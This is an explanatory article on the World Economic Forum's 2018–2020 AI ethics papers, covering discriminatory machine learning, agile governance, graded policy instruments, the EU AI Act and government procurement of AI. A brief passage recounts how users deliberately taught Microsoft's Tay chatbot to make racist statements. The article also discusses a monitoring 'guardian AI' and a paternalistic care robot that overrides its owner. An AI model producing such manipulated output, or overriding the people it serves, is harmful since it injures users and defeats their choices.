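# The World Economic Forum's Early AI Ethics White Papers, 2018 to 2020

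## The World Economic Forum and its first AI papers, 2018

The World Economic Forum is a Geneva-based organisation for cooperation between business and government, best known for its annual meeting at Davos. Between 2018 and 2020 it published a series of white papers and toolkits on artificial intelligence (AI). The Forum's white papers are discussion documents that propose policy but are not binding. Its toolkits provide questions, checklists and templates for particular jobs, such as buying an AI system. Most of these documents address how governments and companies can turn general ethical statements about AI into specific duties, procedures and checks. The first two appeared in the spring of 2018. One was about discrimination by machine learning systems, meaning software that derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and the other was about how governments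 make policy for new technology in general.

### The Forum and its Centre

Swiss law has treated the Forum as a non-governmental organisation since 2015, but its members are companies. Calmettes and Pfister (2025), in *Constructing business authority in global governance*, count 100 "strategic partners" who provide funding, among them Huawei, Novartis and Nestlé. The Forum cannot pass laws or set binding standards, but ministers and chief executives come to Davos, and governments consult its reports and rankings when they design and assess their own policies. A regulator may likewise borrow wording from a white paper on AI, or a company may adopt its procedures, though neither is required to follow it. According to a notice at the front of the World Economic Forum's *Global Technology Governance* (2019), the results do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or of all its members.

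Most of the AI documents came from the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the Forum's technology policy unit, which began in San Francisco and grew into a network of national centres. (The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for the present wave of digital, biological and physical technologies.) The Centre's staff and fellows seconded from companies and governments draft a policy together, then look for a government willing to try it. In Rwanda, for example, the Forum worked on drone rules with the country's civil aviation authority, which gave them legal force. The rules set an acceptable level of risk and left operators to show how they would stay within it. By the Forum's own account in *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), new businesses then set up to deliver medical products, inspect infrastructure and spray crops, and the project led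 to a model framework for other emerging economies.

The Forum turned to AI as statements of principle were multiplying. By early 2018, researchers on fairness and accountability in machine learning, the engineers' association IEEE, the Asilomar conference of AI researchers and a group in Montreal had all issued or drafted one. Amnesty International (2021) names these four as earlier work on which human rights groups could build. Governments followed, and by November 2019 the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, Democracy and Governance* (2019) could set the European Union's guidelines beside five principles from the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, and a draft list from UNESCO's ethics commission. Transparency and accountability appear in all three, but this agreement did not settle how anyone would apply them. The World Economic Forum conceded in 2019 that the principles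 for fairness in machine learning seemed clear but the mechanisms did not, down to the question "Who do people call to make a complaint?" The effort to close this gap was called "principles to practice". It produced, among other things, the Forum's 2019 scheme for matching ethical concerns to policy instruments and its guidelines for public buyers.

### Discrimination through data and through design

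The Forum's Global Future Council on Human Rights, a group of academic, civil society and industry experts, wrote *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning*, which came out in March 2018. The council's co-chair, Erica Kochi, had co-founded the innovation unit of UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The council acknowledged that machine learning affects many rights, including privacy, but said it chose discrimination because of growing evidence that the problem mattered to a wide range of companies around the world. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces this explanation in *New report outlines recommendations on integrating human rights into machine learning* (2018).

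Most of the publicised cases of algorithmic discrimination at the time came from the United States and Europe. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how we teach machines to be fair* (2018) instead uses an example from Indonesia, where the ten top universities are all on Java and a large majority of their students come from Java. A firm that trains a hiring system on educational attainment may exclude people from poorer islands such as Papua without asking where they live. This is discrimination by proxy, in which a seemingly neutral input stands in for a characteristic the firm never recorded.

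The council sorted the causes into data and design. OpenGov Asia, a news site on public-sector technology, gives a detailed summary. One data problem is that a system learns little about people who leave few records, such as residents of rural areas in poor countries or those who decline to share their information. Another is that plentiful data can reflect past discrimination. If a company has promoted fewer women than men, a system trained on its records may rate women as worse hires. This second problem is harder to fix, since collecting more records of the same kind only confirms the pattern.

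Sound data do not settle the matter either. The council listed five ways in which design or deployment can bring discrimination in:

- choosing the wrong model, or the wrong data for it
- building in features that discriminate by accident
- leaving humans out of the oversight
- using systems that nobody can predict or inspect
- discriminating on purpose, with nobody to check it

Kochi, writing in Quartz, gave an example of the second. An engineer in India builds a mortgage model that gives income more weight than punctual repayment. Women have historically earned less, so the model ranks them lower even where they repay more reliably than men. This can happen even when every figure in the data is correct. The first item on the list overlaps with the data problems, and the last is a matter more for the law than for engineers.

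### Four principles and three steps

The council set four principles to address these risks. *Active inclusion* means that developers seek diverse views, especially the norms and values of the people the system will affect. *Fairness* means that they decide which definition of fairness suits their application and prioritize it in both the system's architecture and its evaluation metrics. The *right to understanding* means that a company discloses when machine learning is used in a decision affecting someone's rights, and can explain that decision in terms the user understands and a competent human authority can review. The council wanted leaders to question whether to use a system at all if no such explanation was possible and human rights were at stake. *Access to redress*, called access to remedy in the paper's text, requires a visible way to complain and a prompt process for correcting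 discriminatory results.

Companies were to apply the principles through human rights due diligence, which Analytics India Magazine explains as the continuing steps a company takes to avoid causing or contributing to abuses. The council divided it into three steps. A company first identifies the human rights risks in its operations, ideally using common standards for judging whether training data are adequate and unbiased. It then acts on those risks by creating or strengthening its internal mechanisms for ethical compliance. Kochi is more pointed in Quartz, writing that codes of conduct should set out how the company would hold each person involved in a discriminatory model responsible, and that companies should map risks before release and again for each new use. Finally, the company is open about what it has done, which includes monitoring its systems, working with certified third-party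 auditors, and publishing the audit results with its own response. The council expected large multinationals to go first.

The audit is the most concrete of these proposals, but experience in mining gives some reason for caution. Human Rights Watch (2023) has documented the weaknesses of third-party audits in that industry, where the audited company pays the auditor and the audit firm may be seeking more work from the same client. Publishing the findings helps because outsiders can read them, but the company still pays the auditor. An auditor of machine learning also needs a standard to audit against, and the council treated common standards as something companies and others had yet to develop.

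### An invented lender

When the World Economic Forum (2018) announced the paper, one of its examples was an algorithm that unfairly excludes rural loan applicants because it was trained on mostly urban data. The following example uses an invented lender to quantify the problem.

The lender has 500 urban and 500 rural applicants. In each group, 400 would repay a loan and 100 would not. The lender never asks where applicants live. It approves those with a good history of digital transactions, which 90% of the creditworthy urban applicants have, but only 50% of the creditworthy rural ones, who deal mostly in cash. If we assume for simplicity that no applicant who would fail to repay has such a history, the lender approves 360 urban applicants and 200 rural ones.

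| Measure | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 72% (360 of 500) | 40% (200 of 500) |
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved | 90% (360 of 400) | 50% (200 of 400) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 100% | 100% |
| Share of rejected applicants who would have repaid | 29% (40 of 140) | 67% (200 of 300) |

A real lender would have good reason to use such data. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) studied a large online lender in Mexico and found that transactions on a delivery app predict whether people without a credit record will repay. The problem in the invented case is that some creditworthy people have no transactions to show.

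Applying the fairness principle would reveal the disadvantage to rural applicants, provided the lender compares results by group. To do that, the lender has to find out where applicants live, so leaving location out of the data altogether would hide the problem. Active inclusion might have revealed it sooner if someone had asked rural customers how they handle money. The other two principles, explanation and redress, are weaker here. "You have no transaction history" is a true and understandable explanation, and a rejected farmer who seeks redress sees only her own refusal, not the wider pattern.

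Whether the lender treats rural applicants fairly depends on which comparison it makes. It treats them badly by the first two rows of the table but fairly by the third, since everyone it approves repays, in town and country alike. It can't easily satisfy both tests. Suppose it wants to approve 90% of the creditworthy rural applicants as well, and has no further information about them. It needs 160 more good borrowers from a pool of 300 rejected people, of whom 200 would repay. Choosing at random, it must approve 240 of them, including 80 who default. The repayment rate among its rural borrowers then falls to 82%, so the third row is no longer equal. Better information about cash earners would ease the conflict, but it would cost money.

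The council left the choice of fairness definition and threshold to the people who build the system. This hypothetical lender, whose ratio is 56%, would fail a rule that the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher one, but would pass if the threshold were 50%. This latitude is defensible because a parole board and a mortgage bank need to avoid different errors, but it also lets a company choose a measure it already meets. Outside pressure may narrow that freedom. CGAP's *Algorithm Bias in Credit Scoring*, on lending in developing markets, suggests that providers might think twice if they had to report to a supervisor or investor that they reject 30% of men and 60% of women. A duty to report rejection rates by group would reveal the hypothetical lender's disparity whatever definition of fairness it preferred.

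Human rights organisations soon proposed a firmer basis in human rights law. Access Now's *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how the organisation and its partners drafted the Toronto Declaration for a conference in May 2018. The Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, starts from human rights law that is "universal, binding and actionable", and sets out duties for states, due diligence for companies and a right to an effective remedy. It has no more legal force than the Forum's paper, but it rests on treaties that bind the states that ratified them, whereas the council's framework depended on companies choosing to adopt it.

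### Agile governance

The human rights council addressed companies first because, it observed, regulation tends to lag behind technology. This lag is the subject of the Forum's other paper of that spring, *Agile Governance* (World Economic Forum, 2018). The Forum's website dates the paper 24 April, although Elmi and Davis (2018), both Forum staff, were already citing it in January in *How governance is changing in the 4IR*. The Forum defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" which accepts that governments are no longer the only ones to develop policy. The substance of this definition is in "adaptive" and the clause about governments, since hardly anyone would defend policymaking that is exclusive or unsustainable.

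The idea of agile governance comes from software, where "agile" teams release early versions and revise them as they learn. *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, by Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie, traces it to a 2015 paper that favoured outcomes over rules and self-organisation over central control. That paper came from a Forum council chaired by the head of BSA, the software industry's trade association. The 2018 paper added a list of tools, including policy labs, public-private data sharing, crowdsourced policymaking, direct representation of outside groups in governance, and the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.

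Law is too slow partly because a new business model can take weeks to introduce, while a law takes years to change, as members of the Forum's council on agile governance wrote in Apolitical, a site for public servants. Timing adds to the problem. In 2019 the World Economic Forum invoked the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that nobody can foresee a technology's harm while it is new and easy to change, and that change has become expensive once the harm is plain. City governments faced this dilemma with ride-sharing and short-term letting. By the time many of them pushed back, large numbers of residents relied on the platforms for transport or income and had become a constituency for the companies.

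That example is persuasive, but some of the other evidence is weaker. The World Economic Forum cites a analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that officials have not edited 67% of the current sections of the US federal regulations since writing them. This could mean that the rules are obsolete or just that they still work. Elmi and Davis themselves call it "in some ways unfair" to picture governments as chronically unprepared, since new technologies are hard for any organisation to manage and governments have whole populations to serve.

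Companies were willing to share the work, and executives in an Accenture survey cited by the World Economic Forum (2018) felt that their organisations had a duty to write policies for emerging digital industries. The main objection to sharing it is that voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad rule, but have no such power over a company or campaign group that helped to draft it. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups decide jointly. Calmettes and Pfister argue that the Forum's version has put firms at the centre and often reduced workers and local communities to giving feedback. The Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism* reports that an earlier Forum project had proposed partly replacing decisions between governments with such arrangements.

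In a passage adapted from the 2018 paper, the World Economic Forum replies to its critics that agile governance does not put speed above the duty to protect the governed, and that "in its ideal form" it gives up neither rigour nor representativeness. The Forum argues that involving more groups makes policy more inclusive, and that sharing the workload with companies and civil society maintains checks and balances. Mergenthaler and colleagues, also writing as Forum staff, concede more to the critics, granting that technology companies "do not have a political mandate". They leave it to policymakers to find forms of collaboration that protect rights and that the public accepts as legitimate.

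This answers the charge of haste better than the charge of unaccountability. Including a group lets it be heard, but someone still has to choose who takes part and answer for the result. Accountability depends largely on which tool a government chooses. A sandbox leaves the decision with a public regulator, as Rwanda's drone rules did, but industry self-regulation does not. The Forum's definition covers both, and Elmi and Davis also count self-regulation among the new approaches.

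Governments nevertheless took up agile governance. In *Here's how agile governance could help manage global uncertainty*, Callanan and Dušek (2021), a British minister and a Forum director, reported that a group of countries had adopted it after signing an "Agile Nations Charter". The World Economic Forum (2025) presented a new regulatory platform with the United Arab Emirates as a continuation of the same work. Evidence of results has been harder to find. When the Forum collected examples for regulators in December 2020, it declined to call the collection a guide to good practice because in many cases there was "too little evidence of the impact of these initiatives to definitively recommend them".

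## The 2019 white paper on AI governance

A year after these two papers, on 3 May, the World Economic Forum published *AI Governance: A Holistic Approach to Implement Ethics into AI* (2019), a 20-page paper on how to choose between policy instruments for AI, from legislation to private contracts. Axel Walz, a lawyer and former research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, wrote it with Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI and machine learning. In December, Walz and Firth-Butterfield (2019) published a much longer article, *Implementing Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, in the Duke Law & Technology Review. It follows the same plan and sets out the legal reasoning at length.

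### Ethics as compliance with given values

Both versions define ethical behaviour neutrally, as compliance with specific values, and the article adds that it "does not necessarily mean 'good' behavior". The values may be ones that nearly everyone shares, such as the protection of human life and dignity, but they may also be the rules of a religion or one employer's code of conduct. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of the white paper describes this neutrality as a departure from most documents of the kind.

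Under the definition, a regulator can discuss how to protect a value without first proving that the value is right. One of the article's examples is a home robot that recommends only kosher food suppliers to its Jewish owners. A manufacturer can offer such a robot without a parliament ruling on whether people should keep kosher.

The definition, however, gives no grounds for objecting to a value. A company whose software faithfully applies a discriminatory code of ethics has complied with its own values. That result conflicts with the white paper's own position, which takes it as axiomatic that society must preserve its established ethical principles and treats fundamental rights as a minimum. But somebody then has to decide which values are fundamental, and the paper's whole scheme for choosing instruments depends on that decision.

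### Rules, examples and schools of thought

The white paper first describes two ways to build ethics into the machine itself. A system could learn from how people behave, or it could follow principles that its designers program. The paper argues for programmed principles because a machine that observes people picks up what is common, which may not be ethical. It cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began making racist and inflammatory statements shortly after its launch in 2016 because users deliberately taught it to. As an example of a programmed principle, the paper describes a sentencing algorithm that cannot use data on race.

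Neither example is very strong. Tay learned from saboteurs, so it is a poor test of learning from well-chosen examples. Removing race from the sentencing algorithm's data does not prevent discrimination by proxy, as the Forum's own 2018 paper had explained.

Programmed principles can take two forms. In what the authors call a casuistic approach, designers specify the response situation by situation. A healthcare robot would ask for the patient's consent before acting. In an emergency it would look for an advance directive, and if there was none it would do whatever was most likely to save the patient's life. In a dogmatic approach, the system applies a single school of thought to everything, such as utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The authors reject this because most ethicists draw on several schools, and a machine that blindly followed one would sometimes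 decide unethically. (By their own neutral definition, though, a consistently Kantian machine does comply with a given set of values.)

*AI Governance* settles on case-by-case rules "at least for the time being", and on a written protocol that lets others review the designer's principles. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the white paper also mentions an "ethical switch", which the Forum was developing with partners so that a system could move between schools of thought. The main difficulty with case-by-case rules is that nobody can list all the cases. Another, raised in a citi.io summary also titled *AI Governance*, is that a self-teaching system may start to depart from its programmed responses.

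Another proposal in the white paper is a "guardian AI", a second system that would monitor the first and correct or report its unlawful and unethical decisions. One objection, also raised in the paper, is that a guardian might report a self-driving car every time it broke the speed limit, although keeping to the limit is sometimes more dangerous and the car may only be copying human drivers.

Developers have since combined the white paper's two opposing methods. A large language model first learns from vast amounts of human writing, which is close to the method rejected in the paper. Its developers then train it to follow principles they have written down. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", introduced in 2022, a model revises its answers using a list of principles, and the developers train it on the revised answers. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January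 2026 mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and adds a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, revised several times in 2025, combines firm rules with defaults that users can change.

People still choose the principles, as the white paper recommended, but the model learns them. These documents also do not list cases or follow a single school. The reviewable protocol has held up better than the choice between rules and learning, because outsiders can read both companies' documents and compare them with what the models do. This comparison is necessary because a model trained on a principle may not follow it in an unfamiliar situation.

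### Why technical means are not enough

The World Economic Forum's white paper argues that the people and companies building AI systems will do so ethically only if they are personally committed to it, the law forces them to, or they expect to benefit. This case for regulation holds whichever technique works best. The abstract calls technical solutions insufficient without "legally binding requirements and appropriate economic incentives".

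This argument is about motives, so it would hold even if engineers could make machines follow rules perfectly. It also applies to today's written principles, since the company that writes them can change them. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, some people in the industry privately concede that voluntary commitments will not prevent harmful applications.

Walz and Firth-Butterfield add that regulation can itself create an incentive, because customers may prefer companies that are subject to strict rules. They cite interviews by a Max Planck research group, in which some companies thought that Europe's privacy rules could help them compete abroad. This evidence is modest because it shows only what those companies expected. Confirming that they were right would take sales figures or a comparison with less regulated competitors.

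### Eight instruments and a funding condition

Both versions list eight policy instruments and add money as another means of influence. The strengths and weaknesses in the table come from the article, except the weaknesses of agile governance and funding conditions.

| Instrument | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Binding, enforceable and democratic | Slow, and limited to one territory |
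| International resolutions and treaties | Can bind many states | Long negotiations and vague wording |
| Bilateral investment treaties | Two states can agree faster than many | Broad terms that protect ethical principles only indirectly |
| Self-regulation and technical standards | Draw on industry expertise and cross borders | Little public participation, and possible conflict with competition law |
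| Certification | Similar to standards, with a possible exemption from competition law | Little public participation |
| Contracts | Flexible, and fairly easy to enforce in court | Bind only the parties |
| Soft law, such as guidelines | Quick to write and revise, and can go beyond a minimum consensus | Nobody can enforce it |
| Agile governance | Regulators work with companies before harm occurs | Unclear who answers for the result |
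| Conditions on research funding | Influence a technology from the start | Reach only projects that need the money |

The white paper names no weakness in agile governance, the Forum's own approach, although critics of the Forum could point to accountability as one. It also describes international resolutions as binding, but most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and so was the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, which the paper cites as an example.

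The 2019 white paper supports its case for investment treaties with examples about trade. In its hypothetical example, one country lets companies use AI freely in medical devices and another requires approval first. Free trade between the two would put the stricter country's manufacturers at a disadvantage, so that country would ask its partner to adopt similar rules or seek an exemption for medical devices. The paper's real example, in which South Korea made its regulation of medicines more transparent, comes from a free trade agreement with the EU. A treaty that protects investors would not normally deal with either matter.

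### Universal, group and personal values

The graded governance model matches these instruments to kinds of value. It assigns legislation or treaties to universal values, which include the duty not to harm others, compensation for those harmed, and respect for privacy and autonomy. In support, the white paper cites a German constitutional principle, the *Parlamentsvorbehalt*, under which parliament must decide fundamental questions itself rather than leave them to other policymakers. The principle is meant to ensure an open procedure in which the opposition takes part and the public can comment.

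The white paper suggests certification for values that belong to a group. For example, a buyer who cares about the environment could look for a certificate showing that a manufacturer used only renewable energy. For personal convictions, the paper suggests a contract, which binds only those who sign it. Technical standards and funding conditions can support any of the three grades.

A concern's grade in the model therefore depends mainly on how widely people share the value behind it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute instead describes the model's instruments as "in line with the risk and severity profile of the applications". This reading is understandable, because the white paper separately calls for risk assessments and for binding law where a technology materially affects fundamental rights. But severity does not distinguish the lower grades from each other. A certificate for renewable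 energy belongs to the middle grade because a group cares about it, regardless of how severe the environmental damage is.

### A care robot and a banned doll

The paper's care robot, which helps an elderly person at home, falls under several grades at once. Injuries to its owner and leaks of health data are matters for legislation. In the paper's view, technical standards should settle whether the robot may override its owner's wishes to protect their health. One standard could cover robots that always respect the user's will and another could cover more paternalistic robots, with a certificate to tell buyers which kind they are getting. A contract could settle smaller preferences, such as which relatives the robot may call.

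The paternalistic robot is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. The white paper counts personal autonomy among the values that need legislation, but here it leaves autonomy to the buyer's choice between certificates. The buyer may be a care home or a relative rather than the person whose wishes the robot would override. The paper itself draws a comparison with German law, which requires doctors to respect a valid advance directive. It is unclear why a certified robot should be allowed to ignore a patient's refusal of treatment when a doctor may not.

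Cayla was a talking doll that sent what children said to it over the internet. In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency, banned its sale and ordered the destruction of dolls already sold. According to Walz and Firth-Butterfield, the agency considered the doll effectively a spy on the child and feared that hackers could use it to reach children. The agency later banned similar devices and some smartwatches. Children's privacy is a universal value in Walz and Firth-Butterfield's sense, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects it, so the model correctly points to law.

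The agency did not need a new law about AI, because it could use an existing section of the telecommunications act on prohibited transmitters. The white paper gives other German examples of old rules that fit new machines. When a patient sued over a hip operation that used a computer-assisted milling system called Robodoc, the Federal Court of Justice held that doctors may use a new method only if they tell the patient that it may carry unknown risks. Legislation is slow to pass, but a regulator or court can apply a generally worded law to a product that the legislators never imagined.

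The white paper predicts that most people in Europe and the United States would approve of the Cayla ban, but notes that a developing country short of schools might value a talking educational toy more highly. It also raises the question of whether a company that hears a child express suicidal thoughts through a toy should have to alert the parents, and predicts no worldwide agreement on whether privacy or the child's safety should come first. Both values are universal, so the model assigns both to legislation, but it does not help a legislator choose between them.

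### Red lines and approval before sale

Some of the article's firmest proposals concern whether a product should reach the market at all. The authors suggest that legislators consider "red lines", meaning areas where AI should have little or no role, and they raise three candidates:

- robots that look human
- AI-driven weapons
- AI in political and judicial decisions

The white paper goes furthest in suggesting that legislators could ban humanoid robots outright to protect human dignity, much as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits reproductive cloning. The analogy is weak, because a robot that looks human does not copy any particular person, and the white paper acknowledges that the question needs separate discussion.

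They also want governments to consider requiring approval before a company sells an AI system, as with medicines or new types of car. Their reasons are that self-learning systems can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully trace how some of them reach a decision. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a risk before its extent is certain, though they admit in a footnote that international law does not fully recognise it. Whether a system with one narrow task needs approval would depend on its use. They ask whether governments should completely prohibit artificial general intelligence, which could set its own tasks. A specialised agency could watch for unwanted effects after a product's launch.

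These proposals depend on how much harm a system might do, whereas the graded model sorts concerns by how widely people share a value. A policymaker would therefore have to use both scales, which the white paper does not combine.

The white paper's "magic square" links four factors: technology and innovation, the economy and markets, politics and the state, and people with their society and environment. A change in any of these can affect the others. Privacy law, for instance, restricts how companies use personal data but also encourages them to design products that need less of it. The square is a sensible warning about side effects, but it does not weight the factors or show which to consider first.

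The white paper warns against regulating too early or too late, and argues that people would have regulated nuclear power better if they had foreseen its waste. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the idea that governments get only one attempt, because they can change a rule once they understand the technology better. Changing a rule does not remove waste that already exists, however, so requiring approval before sale makes most sense where the harm would be permanent.

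### Who decides the grade

The article ends with a formula for a good policy mix, "as much legislation as necessary and as much freedom as possible", and adds certification, standards and financial incentives. Few people would disagree with the formula, because the dispute is over how much legislation is necessary. The graded model can be used to settle this only after somebody has decided whether a concern is universal, shared by a group or personal.

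Under the *Parlamentsvorbehalt*, a parliament would have to take up fundamental questions, but the white paper does not say who decides which questions are fundamental. This is often disputed, and companies have an interest in the answer. A manufacturer that would rather not disclose how its product works could describe transparency as a preference of certain customers, to be met with a voluntary certificate, while a consumer group would call it a right.

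The white paper also doesn't say how to resolve conflicts between grades. Suppose a religious community certifies a tutoring robot that steers girls away from science. The community's view is a group value, which calls for certification, but equality between women and men is one of the EU founding values quoted in the paper, which call for law. The paper's commitment to fundamental rights suggests that the law should prevail, though it states no such rule. Even if it did, the community might reply that the state was interfering with its religious freedom, which is also a fundamental right.

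### The risk tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. The American Bazaar's *As AI reshapes our world, Krüger’s vision is clear* describes its categories as running from minimal to unacceptable. Unacceptable practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, have been illegal since February 2025. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit, on matters such as data quality and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Some lower-risk systems have disclosure duties, such as chatbots, which must make clear they are machines. The many remaining systems have few or no specific duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, regardless of how they are used.

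The two schemes often agree. The robot that recommends kosher suppliers would need no special legislation under either. They diverge when the risk to a widely shared value is small, or when a personal preference carries a large risk. For example, a photo app that slightly infringes privacy affects a universal value but might fall into the Act's lowest tier. A person's wish that a care robot never call an ambulance is a personal conviction, so under the graded model a contract would cover it. But if the robot is a medical device that needs outside assessment, its AI would be high-risk under the Act.

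The Act is clearer about who classifies uses by risk. Legislators wrote the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and the Commission can amend the high-risk list within limits. Companies still have some say, because in certain cases a provider may document why its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list.

None of the article's three possible red lines became a general ban in the Act. The Act excludes military systems, has no category for humanoid robots, and treats AI that helps judges interpret the law as high-risk. It does require checks before sale and surveillance afterwards, but for most of the listed high-risk uses the provider carries out the check itself, which is weaker than the official approval Walz and Firth-Butterfield had in mind. This overlap is not evidence that their paper influenced the Act, because they took both ideas from existing rules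 for products such as medicines and cars, which EU legislators already knew.

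## Guidelines for governments buying AI, 2019 to 2022

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, which Walz and Firth-Butterfield listed in 2019 as its main weakness. This matters less when one of the parties is a government. OECD countries spend about 12% of their GDP on public purchases, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), and a company that wants this money has to accept the buyer's terms. From 2019 to 2022 the Forum drafted and tested guidance on what those terms should be for AI. The guidance was mainly for officials who write requests for proposal (RFPs), in which a buyer states its need and invites suppliers to bid.

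### Standards through purchasing

If a ministry buys software only from suppliers who document their training data and admit outside auditors, a supplier may find it cheaper to document the product once and sell the same version to everybody than to prepare a special version for the ministry. Private customers then benefit from the ministry's terms, although no law required them. Kay Firth-Butterfield hoped for this effect when the project began. Eurasia Review's *UK Partners With World Economic Forum To Develop First Artificial Intelligence Procurement* quotes her as saying that governments' buying power can spread such standards "even for products that are sold beyond government". The World Economic Forum's *Pilot* page on the UK cites cybersecurity and cloud computing as areas where governments had already done this.

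The effect depends on how much the supplier needs the sale. A start-up whose first customer is a health service will probably build what the health service asks for. A large software company that earns most of its money from private firms can refuse, or charge extra for a separate version.

The "Unlocking Public Sector AI" project was meant both to set rules for buying AI and to help hesitant officials buy more of it. The World Economic Forum's *Guidelines for AI Procurement* (2019) presents these aims as supporting each other, because clear rules reassure officials and open new markets for companies. But the aims conflict when an honest risk assessment gives officials reason not to buy.

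### Who wrote the guidelines

The UK was the first country to join the project and sent an official to the Centre in San Francisco. Drafting took ten months and included consultation with procurement specialists, academics and civil society, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines*. Fellows from the UK's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce worked with Forum staff. Splunk, which sells data analysis software, helped organise the workshops.

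The Forum published the guidelines on 20 September 2019 and hoped that governments would try them over the next six months. The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells noted at the time, in *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, that the UK had adopted its own draft, with much the same content but closer links to British rules. The final version, the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), came out on 8 June 2020 and is mainly for central government departments. It gives more attention than the Forum's text to liability, the system's lifetime costs, and what happens to the system and its data when the contract ends.

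The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), a toolkit published in the same month, contains the revised guidelines, a workbook of questions for buyers and, according to Local Government Lawyer, a guide to problems that came up when workshop participants applied the guidelines to possible projects. The revised guidelines had five lead authors, including fellows on secondment from the UK government and Deloitte and a director of government affairs at Splunk, so companies that might sell under the guidelines had helped to write them.

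### The ten guidelines

The Forum lists its guidelines in roughly the order a buyer needs them. The table groups them by stage, though several apply to more than one stage.

| Stage | Guideline | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tender | 1. Describe the problem, not the solution | Lets suppliers propose the technology, and leaves room for revision |
| | 2. Define the public benefit and assess risks | Starts an impact assessment, which can end in a decision not to buy |
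| | 3. Fit the purchase into government strategy | Learns from agencies that have tried to buy AI |
| | 5. Check access to data | Finds out whether usable data exist and who is accountable for them |
| | 7. Work in a diverse, multidisciplinary team | Combines technical, legal, ethical and policy skills |
| | 10. Create fair competition | Talks to many suppliers early and avoids dependence on one |
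| In the RFP | 4. Include legislation and codes of practice | Refers bidders to the rules on the data and their use |
| | 6. State the limits of the data | Discloses known gaps and bias, and asks bidders how they would handle them |
| | 8. Require accountability and transparency | Asks for documentation, explanations and sometimes independent audits |
| In the contract and after | 9. Keep the supplier involved | Arranges testing, training and handover |

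Under the guidelines, bidders may receive sample data so that they can write realistic proposals, but they must delete the data afterwards and confirm this in writing. If a proposal without AI would solve the problem better, the buyer should choose it. In 2020 the Forum added that buyers should have access to the data a system uses and produces, and should aim to own that data, so that they can check and correct the system's performance.

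### Deciding how strictly to apply them

An agency that wants a spam filter does not need to go through all this. In 2020 the World Economic Forum added a list of risk factors so that buyers could match their effort to the stakes:

- how sensitive and reliable the data are, and whether people consented to this use of them
- whether the field is under close public scrutiny, as health, policing and welfare are
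- how many people the system affects, how severely, and whether they are vulnerable
- how much money or opportunity the agency or an individual could lose
- whether the system takes over a core function or people's jobs, and how far humans check it

The World Economic Forum's workbook turns these factors into eight yes-or-no questions and links the answers to requirements for the RFP. For example, an agency that lacks the skills to judge a system's performance should ask for independent audits and evidence of earlier uses.

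The factors have no weights or thresholds, and the Forum concedes that they do not determine how risky a project is. It refers buyers to the graded scale in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to the federal government. Under the directive, agencies consider a decision's likely impact on people's rights, their health or well-being, their economic interests, and the sustainability of an ecosystem.

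| Canadian level | Impact | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Brief and reversible |
| 2 | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible |
| 3 | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse |
| 4 | Very high | Perpetual and irreversible |

If a benefits agency wrongly delays a payment by a week, that might be level 2. If it stops payments for months and the claimant loses her home, level 3 is more plausible. The same software could lead to either outcome, so the agency has to assess how it will use the software as well as the software itself.

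### Paying for prototypes first

The Forum's main example of guideline 1 is the GovTech Catalyst, a British scheme for buying new technology in stages. Public bodies submit problems, and experts and a steering group choose a shortlist of 15. Companies then propose solutions, and for each problem, five companies receive up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks. The best two receive up to £500,000 each to develop a product over 12 months, after which the whole public sector can buy the results.

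The government therefore commits at most £1.25 million to a problem, and loses no more than £50,000 on a company whose prototype fails. In a conventional tender, it might have to choose a single supplier based on a written proposal. Twelve weeks is long enough to find out whether software works on the agency's data, but some faults appear only after longer use.

### An invented fraud detector

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% commit fraud. A supplier offers a tool that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants.

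| Claimants | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged claimants have committed fraud, because there are 99 honest claimants for every dishonest one. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, since the tool classifies 94,950 people correctly, although a tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

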